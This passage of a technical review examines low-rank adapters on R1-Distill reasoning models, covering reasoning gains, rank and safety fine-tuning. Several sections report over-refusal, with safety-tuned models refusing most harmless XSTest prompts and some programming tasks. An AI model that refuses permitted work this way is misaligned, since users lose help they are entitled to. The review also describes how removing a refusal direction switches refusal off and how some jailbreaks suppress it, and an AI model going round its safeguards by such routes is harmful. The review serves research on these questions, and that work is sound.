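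A low baseline also affects the gain reported in a later study. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained adapters by RL on five small models, using one GPU for less than 24 hours per run. Their best result came from an adapter on DeepScaleR, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.9 to 40.0. But DeepScaleR averaged 37.0 in both of the ten-run tests above, and from that starting point the adapter adds 3 points instead of 11.

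Two of the paper's other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B, improved on MATH-500 during training, but their final scores on AIME and AMC23 are within 0.1 points of the untrained models' scores on all nine measures. Different weights and fresh random samples would normally produce larger differences. This could be because the final test ran without the adapters, the loading error described earlier.

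Yin and colleagues trained both adapters and full fine-tunes of R1-Distill, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of the two methods. They used 32 samples per question on AIME. Their reported averages do not match their individual scores. The table compares the two methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Training | Reported average | Average of the six benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.6 |
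| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |

Yin and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the individual scores are correct, ordinary LoRA brought no gain, while full fine-tuning added 2.2 points and DoRA added 4.0. The ranking of the trained models is the same either way. Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

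Adapters trained on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had reported averages of 54.8 with LoRA and 55.0 with DoRA. No score was reported for the unadapted model, so it is unclear from these results whether either method improved it.

### The effect of rank

Wang and colleagues tried five ranks on LIMR, a set of 1,390 problems, and Yin and colleagues tried four on their larger dataset. Each study used a different mix of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a study. The last column again averages the benchmark scores.

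| Rank | Tina, best checkpoint | Tina, average of 4 checkpoints | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 41.2 (single run) | 44.5 (ten runs on three benchmarks) | 36.6 |
| 1 | Not tested | Not tested | 34.5 |
| 4 | 47.7 | 46.3 | Not tested |
| 8 | 47.9 | 45.9 | 36.3 |
| 16 | 48.9 | 46.5 | 37.8 |
| 32 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 36.6 |
| 64 | 47.0 | 45.7 | Not tested |

Rank 16 scored highest in both studies, but its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. In the Tina results, the checkpoint averages for all five ranks are within one point of each other. This is expected under the capacity argument, since RL supplies little information for an adapter to store. However, the ranks would also score alike if none of the adapters had learned much, and gains of one or two points over the unadapted model are too small to rule that out.

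Only rank 1 stands out, scoring about two points below the unadapted model. Each rank was trained only once, so this is weak evidence that rank 1 is too small for R1-Distill.

Training can also fail at very high ranks. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained adapters for the base version of Qwen3-8B, which is not a distilled reasoning model, on very difficult mathematics problems. Accuracy was between 76% and 79% for ranks 1 to 32 and 73% at rank 64, but fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Neither larger batches nor sampling more answers per problem helped. In the failed runs, the update was concentrated in a few directions, so the adapters were not using most of their extra rank.

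Thinking Machines Lab did not see this collapse, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to training settings such as batch size and the learning-rate schedule. Khan and colleagues also trained a rank-256 adapter on DeepScaleR without collapse, and its MATH-500 score rose during training. High rank therefore doesn't always cause collapse in RL, but there is no evidence that it helps enough to justify the risk.

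### Does the adapter mainly learn a format?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a small adapter works because RL mostly teaches the model to organise knowledge it already has into reasoning steps and a final answer. Learning this format should take only a small change in the weights, which would leave the model's knowledge largely intact.

Wang and colleagues' first piece of evidence is the training curves. In most runs, the format reward and the length of the answers reached a clear turning point, while the accuracy reward changed gradually. The best checkpoint usually came just before or around that point. They infer that the adapter had finished learning the useful part of the format by then. But if the best checkpoint is largely a matter of luck, its timing is weak evidence for this. The best checkpoint also came after the turning point in two runs, and the runs on LIMR had no turning point.

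The format-only run tests more directly whether the adapter mainly learns a format. Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and rewarded only features such as layout, length, thinking tags, number of reasoning steps and absence of repetition. If the adapter mainly learns a format, this change should reduce accuracy only slightly.

The best format-only checkpoint scored 50.56 at step 850, and the best standard checkpoint scored 49.45 at step 500. Wang and colleagues conclude that training without the accuracy reward works but takes longer. The other checkpoints do not support the claim that it takes longer. Across all 17, the format-only run averaged 46.2 and the standard run 45.8. From step 550 onwards, the averages were 47.8 and 45.6. The accuracy reward had no visible benefit at any stage apart from the single high score at step 500.

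This result is consistent with the format hypothesis, but the two runs may also look alike because neither changed the model much. Both averaged less than two points above the ten-run baseline. A format-only run would be more informative in a setting where ordinary RL clearly improves the model.

It is also unclear what format R1-Distill still had to learn, since it already puts its reasoning between thinking tags. It may have learned to finish sooner. During training, responses that reached 3,584 tokens were cut off, often before the final answer, in which case they would usually have earned neither reward. Finishing sooner could also raise test scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, and that those close to the 32,768-token test limit were almost always wrong.

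In the run with a stricter limit of 10,000 tokens, answers peaked at about 4,000 tokens during training, and the checkpoints had the same average score as those from the other runs. The stricter limit therefore made little difference to the scores, although the adapter may still have shortened the longest answers in testing.

A better test would count how many answers the model leaves unfinished with and without the adapter, then compare accuracy on the questions where both versions finish. If the adapter's advantage disappears on those questions, the adapter has taught the model to finish its answers rather than to solve harder problems. The marking program also affects scores. Yin and colleagues measured 72.0 for the unadapted 1.5B model on MATH-500, while DeepSeek reported 83.9. If a marking program rejects some correct answers because of their layout, an adapter can raise the score by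 changing only the layout.

### Teaching a chat model to reason with rank 1

An adapter can improve a model more if the model has not already been distilled. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning traces consistently improved ordinary chat models, while most RL on R1-Distill models did not produce consistent gains. For example, full fine-tuning on one small set of R1 traces raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's AIME 2025 score from 7.3 to 21.0.

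In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 R1 reasoning traces, repeated five times. They used an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible for an ordinary adapter, on all seven projections in each of the 64 layers. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. They also fully fine-tuned the model for comparison.

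| Benchmark | Starting model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The last column is the adapter's gain divided by the gain from full fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, the adapter added 26.7 points and full fine-tuning added 36.7, so the adapter achieved 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

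On AIME, the starting model answered 7 questions correctly, the adapter 15 and full fine-tuning 18, so one more correct answer for the adapter would raise the recovery from 73% to 82%. On GPQA, the adapter and full fine-tuning differ by two questions out of 198. These differences are too small to show how far rank 1 falls short of full fine-tuning, or whether it does at all. The improvement over the starting model is much clearer, particularly on MATH-500, where the adapter solved 38 more problems.

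Hugging Face suggests ranks much higher than 1 for SFT, but even a rank-1 adapter on a 32B model could store much of the information in these 1,000 traces because they contain only about 10 million tokens.

With the adapter switched on, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is in effect a distilled reasoning model.

### What single adapter directions respond to

A rank-1 adapter is easier to inspect than a higher-rank one. Its A matrix has one row, so Ax is a single number that measures how strongly the input x points in one direction. An adapter on seven projections in each of 64 layers produces 448 of these numbers for every token.

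Ward and colleagues looked for patterns in three steps:

1. Run the training texts through the model and record all 448 numbers at each token.
2. For each direction, collect the 64 passages where its number was largest.
3. Ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common and to judge whether the description fits all of them.

One of the adapter's directions responded to the word "Wait", which R1 often writes before it reconsiders a step. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. Ward and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to interpret. Overall, 22% of the directions had one clear meaning, about the same rate as for individual neurons in the starting model's MLPs. The directions responded more often than those neurons to solutions, problem instructions, mathematical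 symbols and phrases that organise reasoning.

A direction can mix several patterns, so Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers. It separated them into about 2,000 features, 62% of which had one clear meaning. Some responded to hesitations such as "Hmm", and others to the word "is" in mathematical definitions or to the formula for the volume of a sphere.

The adapter therefore responds to the style of R1's reasoning and to mathematical content. This doesn't settle the format hypothesis, because an adapter could respond to a formula and still only change the wording that follows it. Another reason is that Ward and colleagues trained a chat model with SFT, while the hypothesis concerns RL on a model that already reasons.

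Removing the adapter's components one at a time had the largest effect in the MLPs, especially the gate projections, and in layers 44 to 46 and 62. The adapted model still beat the starting model without any of the adapter's attention components, but removing the MLP components sharply reduced performance, to below the starting model on one of the three benchmarks. This agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that MLP adapters learn better than attention adapters.

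Evidence that individual directions cause particular behaviour is weaker. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding single directions to its activations, but the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength for a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and go back over its work. At that strength, the effect may come from the size of the disturbance rather than the meaning of the direction. The feature descriptions also depend on a language model's reading of selected passages, which Ward and colleagues suspect often misses a feature's true role.

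## Adapters trained to refuse harmful requests

R1-Distill models reason well but often comply with harmful requests, so an adapter has more room to improve their refusals than their mathematics. The main study on these models found that a very small adapter can teach them to refuse harmful requests with little loss of reasoning ability. The study did not check whether the adapted models still answer harmless questions. Results on other models suggest that the same training data can make a model refuse many harmless questions.

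### Safety without an adapter

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested all six R1-Distill models on StrongREJECT and on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks written by language models. The responses were judged by Llama-Guard, which had agreed with human labels on 88% of 272 sample responses, more than any of the three other judges they tried. The researchers repeated the tests with an empty chain of thought, which forced each model to answer immediately. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard labelled safe.

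| R1-Distill model | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, empty chain of thought | WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak, empty chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 48.8 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 89.2 |
| Llama-8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 48.8 | 96.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 54.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 57.2 | 98.8 |
| Llama-70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 98.8 |

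The full-size R1 scored 84.7% on StrongREJECT, well above every distilled model, but only 62.8% on WildJailbreak. Part of its lead on StrongREJECT may be due to its size or to the round of RL for harmless responses that DeepSeek gave R1 but not the distilled models.

Part of the improvement with an empty chain of thought is automatic, because the judge has no reasoning to mark as unsafe. Jiang and colleagues also judged the reasoning and the final answers separately, for R1 and the six distilled models together. On StrongREJECT, 57% of the chains of thought were unsafe, but about two fifths of those still led to a safe answer, and 63.5% of all final answers were safe. With an empty chain of thought, every model scored at least 95%, so skipping the reasoning must have changed many of the answers too. An adapter that only taught a model to stop reasoning about harmful requests could score very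 high on safety.

It is harder to tell whether distillation made these models less safe, because only the 70B model started as a chat model with refusal training that distillation could weaken. Jiang and colleagues compared only the 70B model with its starting model, using GPT-4o to judge which of two responses was safer. GPT-4o chose the starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in 45.7% of 350 selected pairs and the distilled model in 32.3%. When the distilled model was compared with the base model Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o chose the distilled model 76.6% of the time.

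Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, using a Chinese-language test called CHiSafetyBench. It has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, and risky questions that a model should refuse. They compared each distilled model with a chat model that they described as its starting model, which is correct only for the 70B pair. The table shows percentages.

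| CHiSafetyBench measure | Six chat models, average | Six R1-Distill models, average | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 76.2 | 74.0 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Refusals | 60.7 | 59.4 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Responsible responses | 55.6 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| Harmful responses | 5.6 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

On average, the distilled models refused slightly less often than the chat models but also gave fewer harmful responses. In the 70B pair, the only true before-and-after comparison, distillation increased refusals and halved harmful responses. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for the same two models in English. The tests cover different kinds of harm, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation improved the Llama models' understanding of Chinese.

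*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, concludes that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. The evidence that the R1-Distill models are unsafe is much stronger than the evidence that distillation made them unsafe.

### The safety tax

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) named this loss the safety tax and measured it with full fine-tuning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in the model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not fall.

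Huang and colleagues trained three 32B models: R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B. The last two are versions of Qwen's chat model that other teams had trained on small sets of reasoning traces. Each run made five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, taken from one of two datasets:

- **DirectRefusal** gives every request the same one-sentence chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
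- **SafeChain**, which Jiang and colleagues created, has long chains of thought that discuss the request before a safe answer. R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote them.

A judge model then labelled each model's answers to 1,000 test requests from BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers and the accuracy on GPQA.

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: DirectRefusal | Harmful: SafeChain | GPQA: before | GPQA: DirectRefusal | GPQA: SafeChain |
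|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 |

DirectRefusal removed most harmful answers but lowered GPQA scores by 15 to 23 points. The s1.1 model's MATH-500 score also fell from 91.6 to 48.8, a loss of 214 problems out of 500, which is far too large to be chance. SafeChain lowered scores less but was also less effective at removing harmful answers. It lowered R1-Distill's GPQA score by only one point, or two questions, but left 42% of its answers harmful. It lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by eight points and did not improve its safety at all.

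The design of DirectRefusal may explain much of the loss. Every example pairs a harmful request with a one-sentence chain of thought, so the data contains no examples of long reasoning about harmless questions. The model could learn to skip its reasoning on all questions, or to refuse them all. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that models fully fine-tuned on this dataset often refused programming tasks unless the test software started the answer for them. A refused problem counts as wrong even if the model could have solved it. Huang and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were refusals, so the size of the tax doesn't show how much ability the models lost.

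Training on a broader mixture of data can harm reasoning much less. Jiang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, 55% of which are harmless requests. Its safety score on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 53.4%, and its MATH-500 score barely changed (83.4 before, 83.6 after). Huang and colleagues had used only harmful requests from the same dataset, which may be why their training reduced reasoning ability and Jiang and colleagues' training did not.

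Harmless examples alone are not enough to preserve accuracy, though. Jiang and colleagues also trained the 7B model on the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, which have no long chain of thought. Safety on StrongREJECT reached 95.2%, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

Some of Jiang and colleagues' reasoning scores are unreliable because they took one answer per question. After training on SafeChain, R1-Distill-Llama-8B appeared to improve from 16.7 to 43.3 on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek had reported 50.4 for the same model before safety training. On HumanEval, the 7B model rose from 39.0 to 63.4. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the test software lowered the original model's score by starting its answers with an introduction to the code, which made it skip its reasoning.

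Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the whole R1 family on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with reasoning problems. Across the six distilled models, refusals on the Chinese test rose from 59.4% to 66.9% and harmful responses fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The paper's introduction reports an 18.39-point increase in refusals across all seven models, but the figures in its results table give 8.39. The largest loss on MATH-500 was 3.1 points, for the 8B model, and losses on LiveCodeBench ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points. These results show that full fine-tuning for safety need not greatly reduce reasoning performance. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without the reasoning problems, so their experiment doesn't show how much those problems helped.

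### Rank-1 adapters on three R1-Distill models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether a smaller update could preserve reasoning ability even with DirectRefusal, the dataset that had reduced it most. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and changed the examples to fit DeepSeek's chat template.

| Setting | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Rank-1 B and A on the MLP projections | All weights |
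| α | 16 | None |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

On the 8B model, such an adapter has about 1.8 million trained parameters, or 0.02% of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved and tested every model after each training pass. To measure safety, they used Llama-Guard to classify the model's most probable answer to each request in StrongREJECT and BeaverTails. To measure reasoning, they used AIME 2024, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They removed the introductory text from the programming tests so that models could refuse a task.

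The safety score must be the share of responses labelled safe, although the paper defines it differently. Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe a drop of about 0.03 in the score as falling short of full fine-tuning, which only makes sense if higher scores are better.

On both safety sets, the adapters made the models much safer while keeping most of their reasoning, whereas full fine-tuning made them safe at a clear cost in accuracy. The results appear mainly in charts, so there are few exact figures:

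- **7B:** The best adapter checkpoints scored higher than the original model on all the reasoning tasks. Their safety scores were about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning, equivalent to about nine of the 310 StrongREJECT requests.
- **14B:** Safety was similar to full fine-tuning, but reasoning was consistently slightly worse than in the original model. The gap was clearest on AIME, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

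The 7B result probably doesn't mean that refusal training improved reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared the best of ten checkpoints with a single original model, which favours the adapter, as checkpoint selection did in *Tina*. The small losses on the 14B model are more informative, because choosing the best checkpoint should have hidden them.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is also not quite fair, because both methods used the same learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so the shared rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning, too low for the adapter, or both. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning might have taught refusal with less damage. The experiment shows that this adapter recipe works much better than this full fine-tuning recipe, but not that the low rank is the reason. The next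 section examines that question, along with the effects of rank, module and layer.

Even without LoRA, safety training can limit which weights change. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a safety training method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

### Over-refusal and jailbreaks

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreak prompts or harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An adapter could therefore pass their tests by refusing anything that mentions a weapon or a drug, and mathematics and programming questions would rarely reveal this. The paper also reports no separate safety score for the chain of thought, although Jiang and colleagues had found that unsafe reasoning often comes before a safe answer.

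Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, tested both over-refusal and jailbreaks, mainly on Qwen3 models. They compared their own method with several others:

- STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples in which a larger model reasons about the request with the help of a safety policy.
- SafePath adds a short safety cue to the model's reasoning.
- DirectRefusal and SafeChain are the datasets described above.

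The paper states that every configuration used LoRA at rank 32 on the query and value projections, and that the existing methods otherwise used the settings from their original papers. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-1.7B. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused, and reasoning is the average score across AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Safety training | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
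|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 51.1 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| DirectRefusal | 5.8 | 35.8 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| SafeChain | 57.5 | 43.9 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 7.7 | 46.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| SafePath | 36.4 | 49.3 | 1.2 | 64.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.6 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

The DirectRefusal row supports Xue and Mirzasoleiman's main finding. An adapter trained on that dataset made the model much safer on StrongREJECT and lowered its reasoning score by less than one point. But the model also refused 62% of harmless prompts. Over-refusal was 84% on the 0.6B model and 32% on the 4B model, so it may decrease with model size. Jailbreaks still worked more than a third of the time on the 1.7B model.

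These adapters had a higher rank than Xue and Mirzasoleiman's and were attached to attention in Qwen3 instead of the MLP in R1-Distill, so the R1-Distill adapters may over-refuse less. Still, the training data is weak in both cases because it contains no harmless requests. Anyone who trains a refusal adapter on DirectRefusal should test it on XSTest or a similar set before using it. A later section covers another way to limit over-refusal, switching the adapter on only when a request looks risky.

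No single safety score is enough to judge the other methods. STAR-1 did nearly as well as DirectRefusal on StrongREJECT with far less over-refusal, but barely improved resistance to jailbreaks. SafePath preserved reasoning ability but had almost no effect on safety. SafeChain made the model more harmful on StrongREJECT. Qwen3-1.7B was already safer on this test than Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain-trained R1-Distill models, so imitating an R1-Distill teacher may have weakened its existing tendency to refuse.

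### ThinkSafe: training on the model's own refusals

ThinkSafe had the best balance of the methods in the table. It uses LoRA, but differs from the other methods mainly in who writes the training data. Lee and colleagues' hypothesis is that a model which complies with a harmful request can often still recognise the harm. They therefore ask the model itself to write the refusals, in four steps:

1. Take harmful requests from SafeChain and put an instruction before each one, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse.
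2. Let the original model write a chain of thought and a refusal. It also answers harmless requests, without the added instruction.
3. Pass all the responses to Llama-Guard-3-8B and keep only those it labels safe.
4. Remove the added instruction and train the adapter on the remaining responses for three passes. The adapter learns to refuse without being told to.

The argument for this method is that training on unfamiliar text forces the model to change in ways that have nothing to do with safety. Lee and colleagues express this with KL divergence, the measure used to train the *Resa* adapters:

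KL(r, p) = −log a + KL(r, p⁺)

Here p is the distribution of the model's own responses to a request, and a is the chance that such a response passes the safety filter. p⁺ is the distribution of the model's responses that pass the filter, and r is the distribution of the training responses. If a quarter of the model's responses are safe, the first term is −log 0.25, or about 1.39, and no choice of safe training data can reduce it. The second term is zero only if the training responses have the same distribution as the model's own safe responses, and a teacher with a different style makes it larger.

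The added instruction also changes how the model writes, so ThinkSafe has a second term of its own on harmful requests. Lee and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model than teacher data does only if this change is small enough. They acknowledge that staying close doesn't guarantee good reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B, SafeChain, which uses a teacher's responses, lowered the reasoning score by four points and ThinkSafe lowered it by half a point, which fits the theory. STAR-1 fits less well, because it also uses a teacher but didn't lower the score.

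Lee and colleagues also trained R1-Distill models from 1.5B to 8B and report large safety gains with competitive reasoning performance. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe produced a safer model than GRPO, with similar reasoning performance, in about a seventh of the time, including the time to generate the training data.

### SafeReAct: restoring suppressed refusals

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, similarly propose that R1-Distill models still have the internal mechanisms for refusal, but that reasoning suppresses them. Their method, SafeReAct, trains LoRA adapters on a few layers to bring these mechanisms back.

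Changing only the prompt made the models safer. With a prompting method called ICD, the share of harmful responses from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 29% to 1%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, also fell, from 88% to 77%, so even a safety prompt can make a model less accurate on other tasks.

Li and colleagues then removed weights associated with reasoning. They scored each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the input it receives. They set to zero the weights that scored in the top 40% on reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on safety data. The 7B and 8B models then gave clearly fewer harmful responses. Removing a random 20% of weights had no such effect.

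This control is weak because the first method removes weights that matter for reasoning, while a random selection includes many that hardly matter for anything. The first method may therefore damage the model more, and a damaged model may write answers too confused to be harmful. A better control would remove equally important weights that have no special connection to reasoning. Jiang and colleagues' results with an empty chain of thought are stronger evidence that refusal is suppressed, because those models kept all their weights and still gave safe answers almost every time.

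SafeReAct uses the model with the removed weights as a guide. Training adjusts the adapters to reduce two distances between activations:

- **Alignment:** On harmful requests, the adapted model's activations should match those of the guide, which also receives a reminder not to produce harmful content.
- **Retention:** On about 1,000 reasoning problems from the LIMO dataset, the adapted model's activations should match those of the original model.

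Training begins with all the weight on alignment and ends with equal weight on alignment and retention. At step t of T, the weights are proportional to 1 − t/(2T) for alignment and t/(2T) for retention. Training needs harmful requests, which come from the HarmBench dataset, but no written refusals, so it avoids teaching the model another model's style.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the 7B, 8B and 14B R1-Distill models and on OpenThinker-7B, another reasoning model. They report that it made the models much safer on harmful prompts without weakening their reasoning, and that results were similar on a medical model. Retention protects activations only on reasoning problems, so it does not directly protect the model's responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Over-refusal needs a separate test, as it does with DirectRefusal.

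There may also be no earlier, safer version of the R1-Distill models for SafeReAct to restore. Li and colleagues note that the series did not start from safety-trained models, which is true of the three sizes they tested. Any tendency these models have to refuse may come from examples of refusals in their original training text or in DeepSeek's distillation data. An adapter could still strengthen that tendency.

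## Why a small update can add refusal and spare reasoning

Training rank-1 adapters made R1-Distill models refuse harmful requests with little loss of reasoning ability, while full fine-tuning on the same refusals reduced that ability much more. Xue and Mirzasoleiman propose that refusal depends on only a few directions in the model. Full fine-tuning changes many more, and they conjecture that the unnecessary changes damage weights the model needs for reasoning. A low-rank adapter cannot make most of those changes.

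### What a rank-1 update does

For an input x, a rank-1 update adds

s(Ax)B

to the matrix's output, where s is the scaling factor. The single number Ax sets the strength of the push, and B sets its direction.

Suppose A = (1, 0), a harmful request produces the input x = (3, 1) and a mathematics problem produces x = (0, 4). Then Ax is 3 for the harmful request and 0 for the mathematics problem. If B points towards refusal, the update pushes the model to refuse the harmful request and leaves its work on the mathematics problem unchanged.

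To see how many directions full fine-tuning changes, Xue and Mirzasoleiman subtracted the original weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from the fully tuned ones and computed the stable rank of each difference:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, σ₂ the next largest, and so on. Singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 127/100 = 1.27, so that matrix is close to rank 1. Four equal values give a stable rank of 4. In most layers of the fully tuned model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100, whereas a rank-1 update always has a stable rank of 1.

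These values are well above 1 but low for matrices of this size. The model's activations contain 5,120 numbers, and a random 5,120 × 5,120 matrix would have a stable rank of about 1,280. The measurement doesn't show that the extra directions caused the loss of reasoning. A direct test would use the extraction method described earlier to keep only the largest component of each update from full fine-tuning, then check whether the model still refuses and regains its reasoning ability.

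### How many directions refusal uses

The idea that refusal is simple comes from experiments on ordinary chat models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. When they removed the direction of this difference from the activations at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

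Later work found more than one direction, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing, and some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A rank-1 update could use both directions, with A reading the harm direction and B writing the refusal direction.

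*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, but steering the model along any of them produced the same trade-off, in which more refusal also meant more over-refusal.

Steering adds the same vector to every input, while the update an adapter adds depends on Ax. An adapter can therefore avoid the trade-off if its A matrices separate harmful requests from harmless ones. DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests, so nothing in the training penalises a large Ax on a harmless one. This could explain why Lee and colleagues' DirectRefusal adapter for Qwen3-1.7B refused so many harmless XSTest prompts, which resemble harmful requests, but barely affected reasoning, since mathematics problems don't resemble them.

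The success of rank-1 adapters shows only that refusal needs few directions in each matrix. An adapter on three MLP projections in each of the 14B model's 48 layers contains 144 rank-1 updates, each with its own A and B, so its success does not show that refusal has a single direction in R1-Distill.

### Comparing ranks, projections and layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the adapter on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to find the smallest one that works. They compared the Pareto frontiers of each version's saved checkpoints. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint of that version scores better on safety or reasoning without scoring worse on the other.

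| Adapters compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 and higher ranks, on the MLP | Rank 1 was best on AIME and best or nearly best on GPQA |
| MLP alone, and MLP with attention | Similar |
| Up, gate or down projection alone, and the full MLP | Up alone was better than the full MLP; gate alone and down alone were worse |
| Early layers (5–20), middle (17–32) and late (25–40), on the up projection | Middle was best |

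Adapting the 16 middle layers worked as well as adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA, but slightly less well on the two programming tests. The 16-layer adapter has 16 × (5,120 + 13,824) = 303,104 trained parameters, about 0.002% of the model.

The rank comparison is good evidence that rank 1 is enough, but only weakly suggests that it is better than higher ranks. AIME scores vary by chance, so a frontier drawn from ten checkpoints tends to include those that scored well by luck. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept α at 16, so the scaling factor was 16 at rank 1 and would be 4 at rank 4.

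The result for the up projection is harder to explain. All three MLP projections have the same number of trained parameters at a given rank, so capacity is not the reason. If refusal worked by adding one fixed direction to the activations passed between layers, the down projection should be the best place to train it, because its output is added directly to those activations. The effect of an update to the up projection is multiplied by the gate result before it passes through the down projection, so it varies more between tokens. That might make the update more selective, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the question open. They also did not test adapters on attention alone. Lee and colleagues' adapters, which were only on the query and value projections, also taught refusal, so a model can learn it without changes to the MLP.

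The three sets of layers overlap, and half of the late set is also in the middle set. The comparison therefore suggests that layers 17 to 24 matter but can't locate refusal precisely. A middle position makes sense because the model needs some layers to recognise a harmful request and others to turn that recognition into an answer. Earlier work on chat models also found the clearest refusal directions in the middle layers.

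### A linear model of the safety tax

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their account with a simplified model that has one weight matrix, W, and no nonlinear functions. Each task has a set of useful input directions and a correct matrix, Θ. An input consists of a signal of strength s in the useful directions and noise of strength σ in all the others. The correct output depends only on the signal. The average squared error on a task is then

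L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖P⊥W‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. P keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the useful directions, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The first term penalises wrong responses to the signal, and the second penalises any response to noise.

There are two tasks, a base task that stands for reasoning and a new task that stands for refusal. Training starts from the correct matrix for the base task, Θ(base), and uses data only from the new task. The theorems make three main assumptions:

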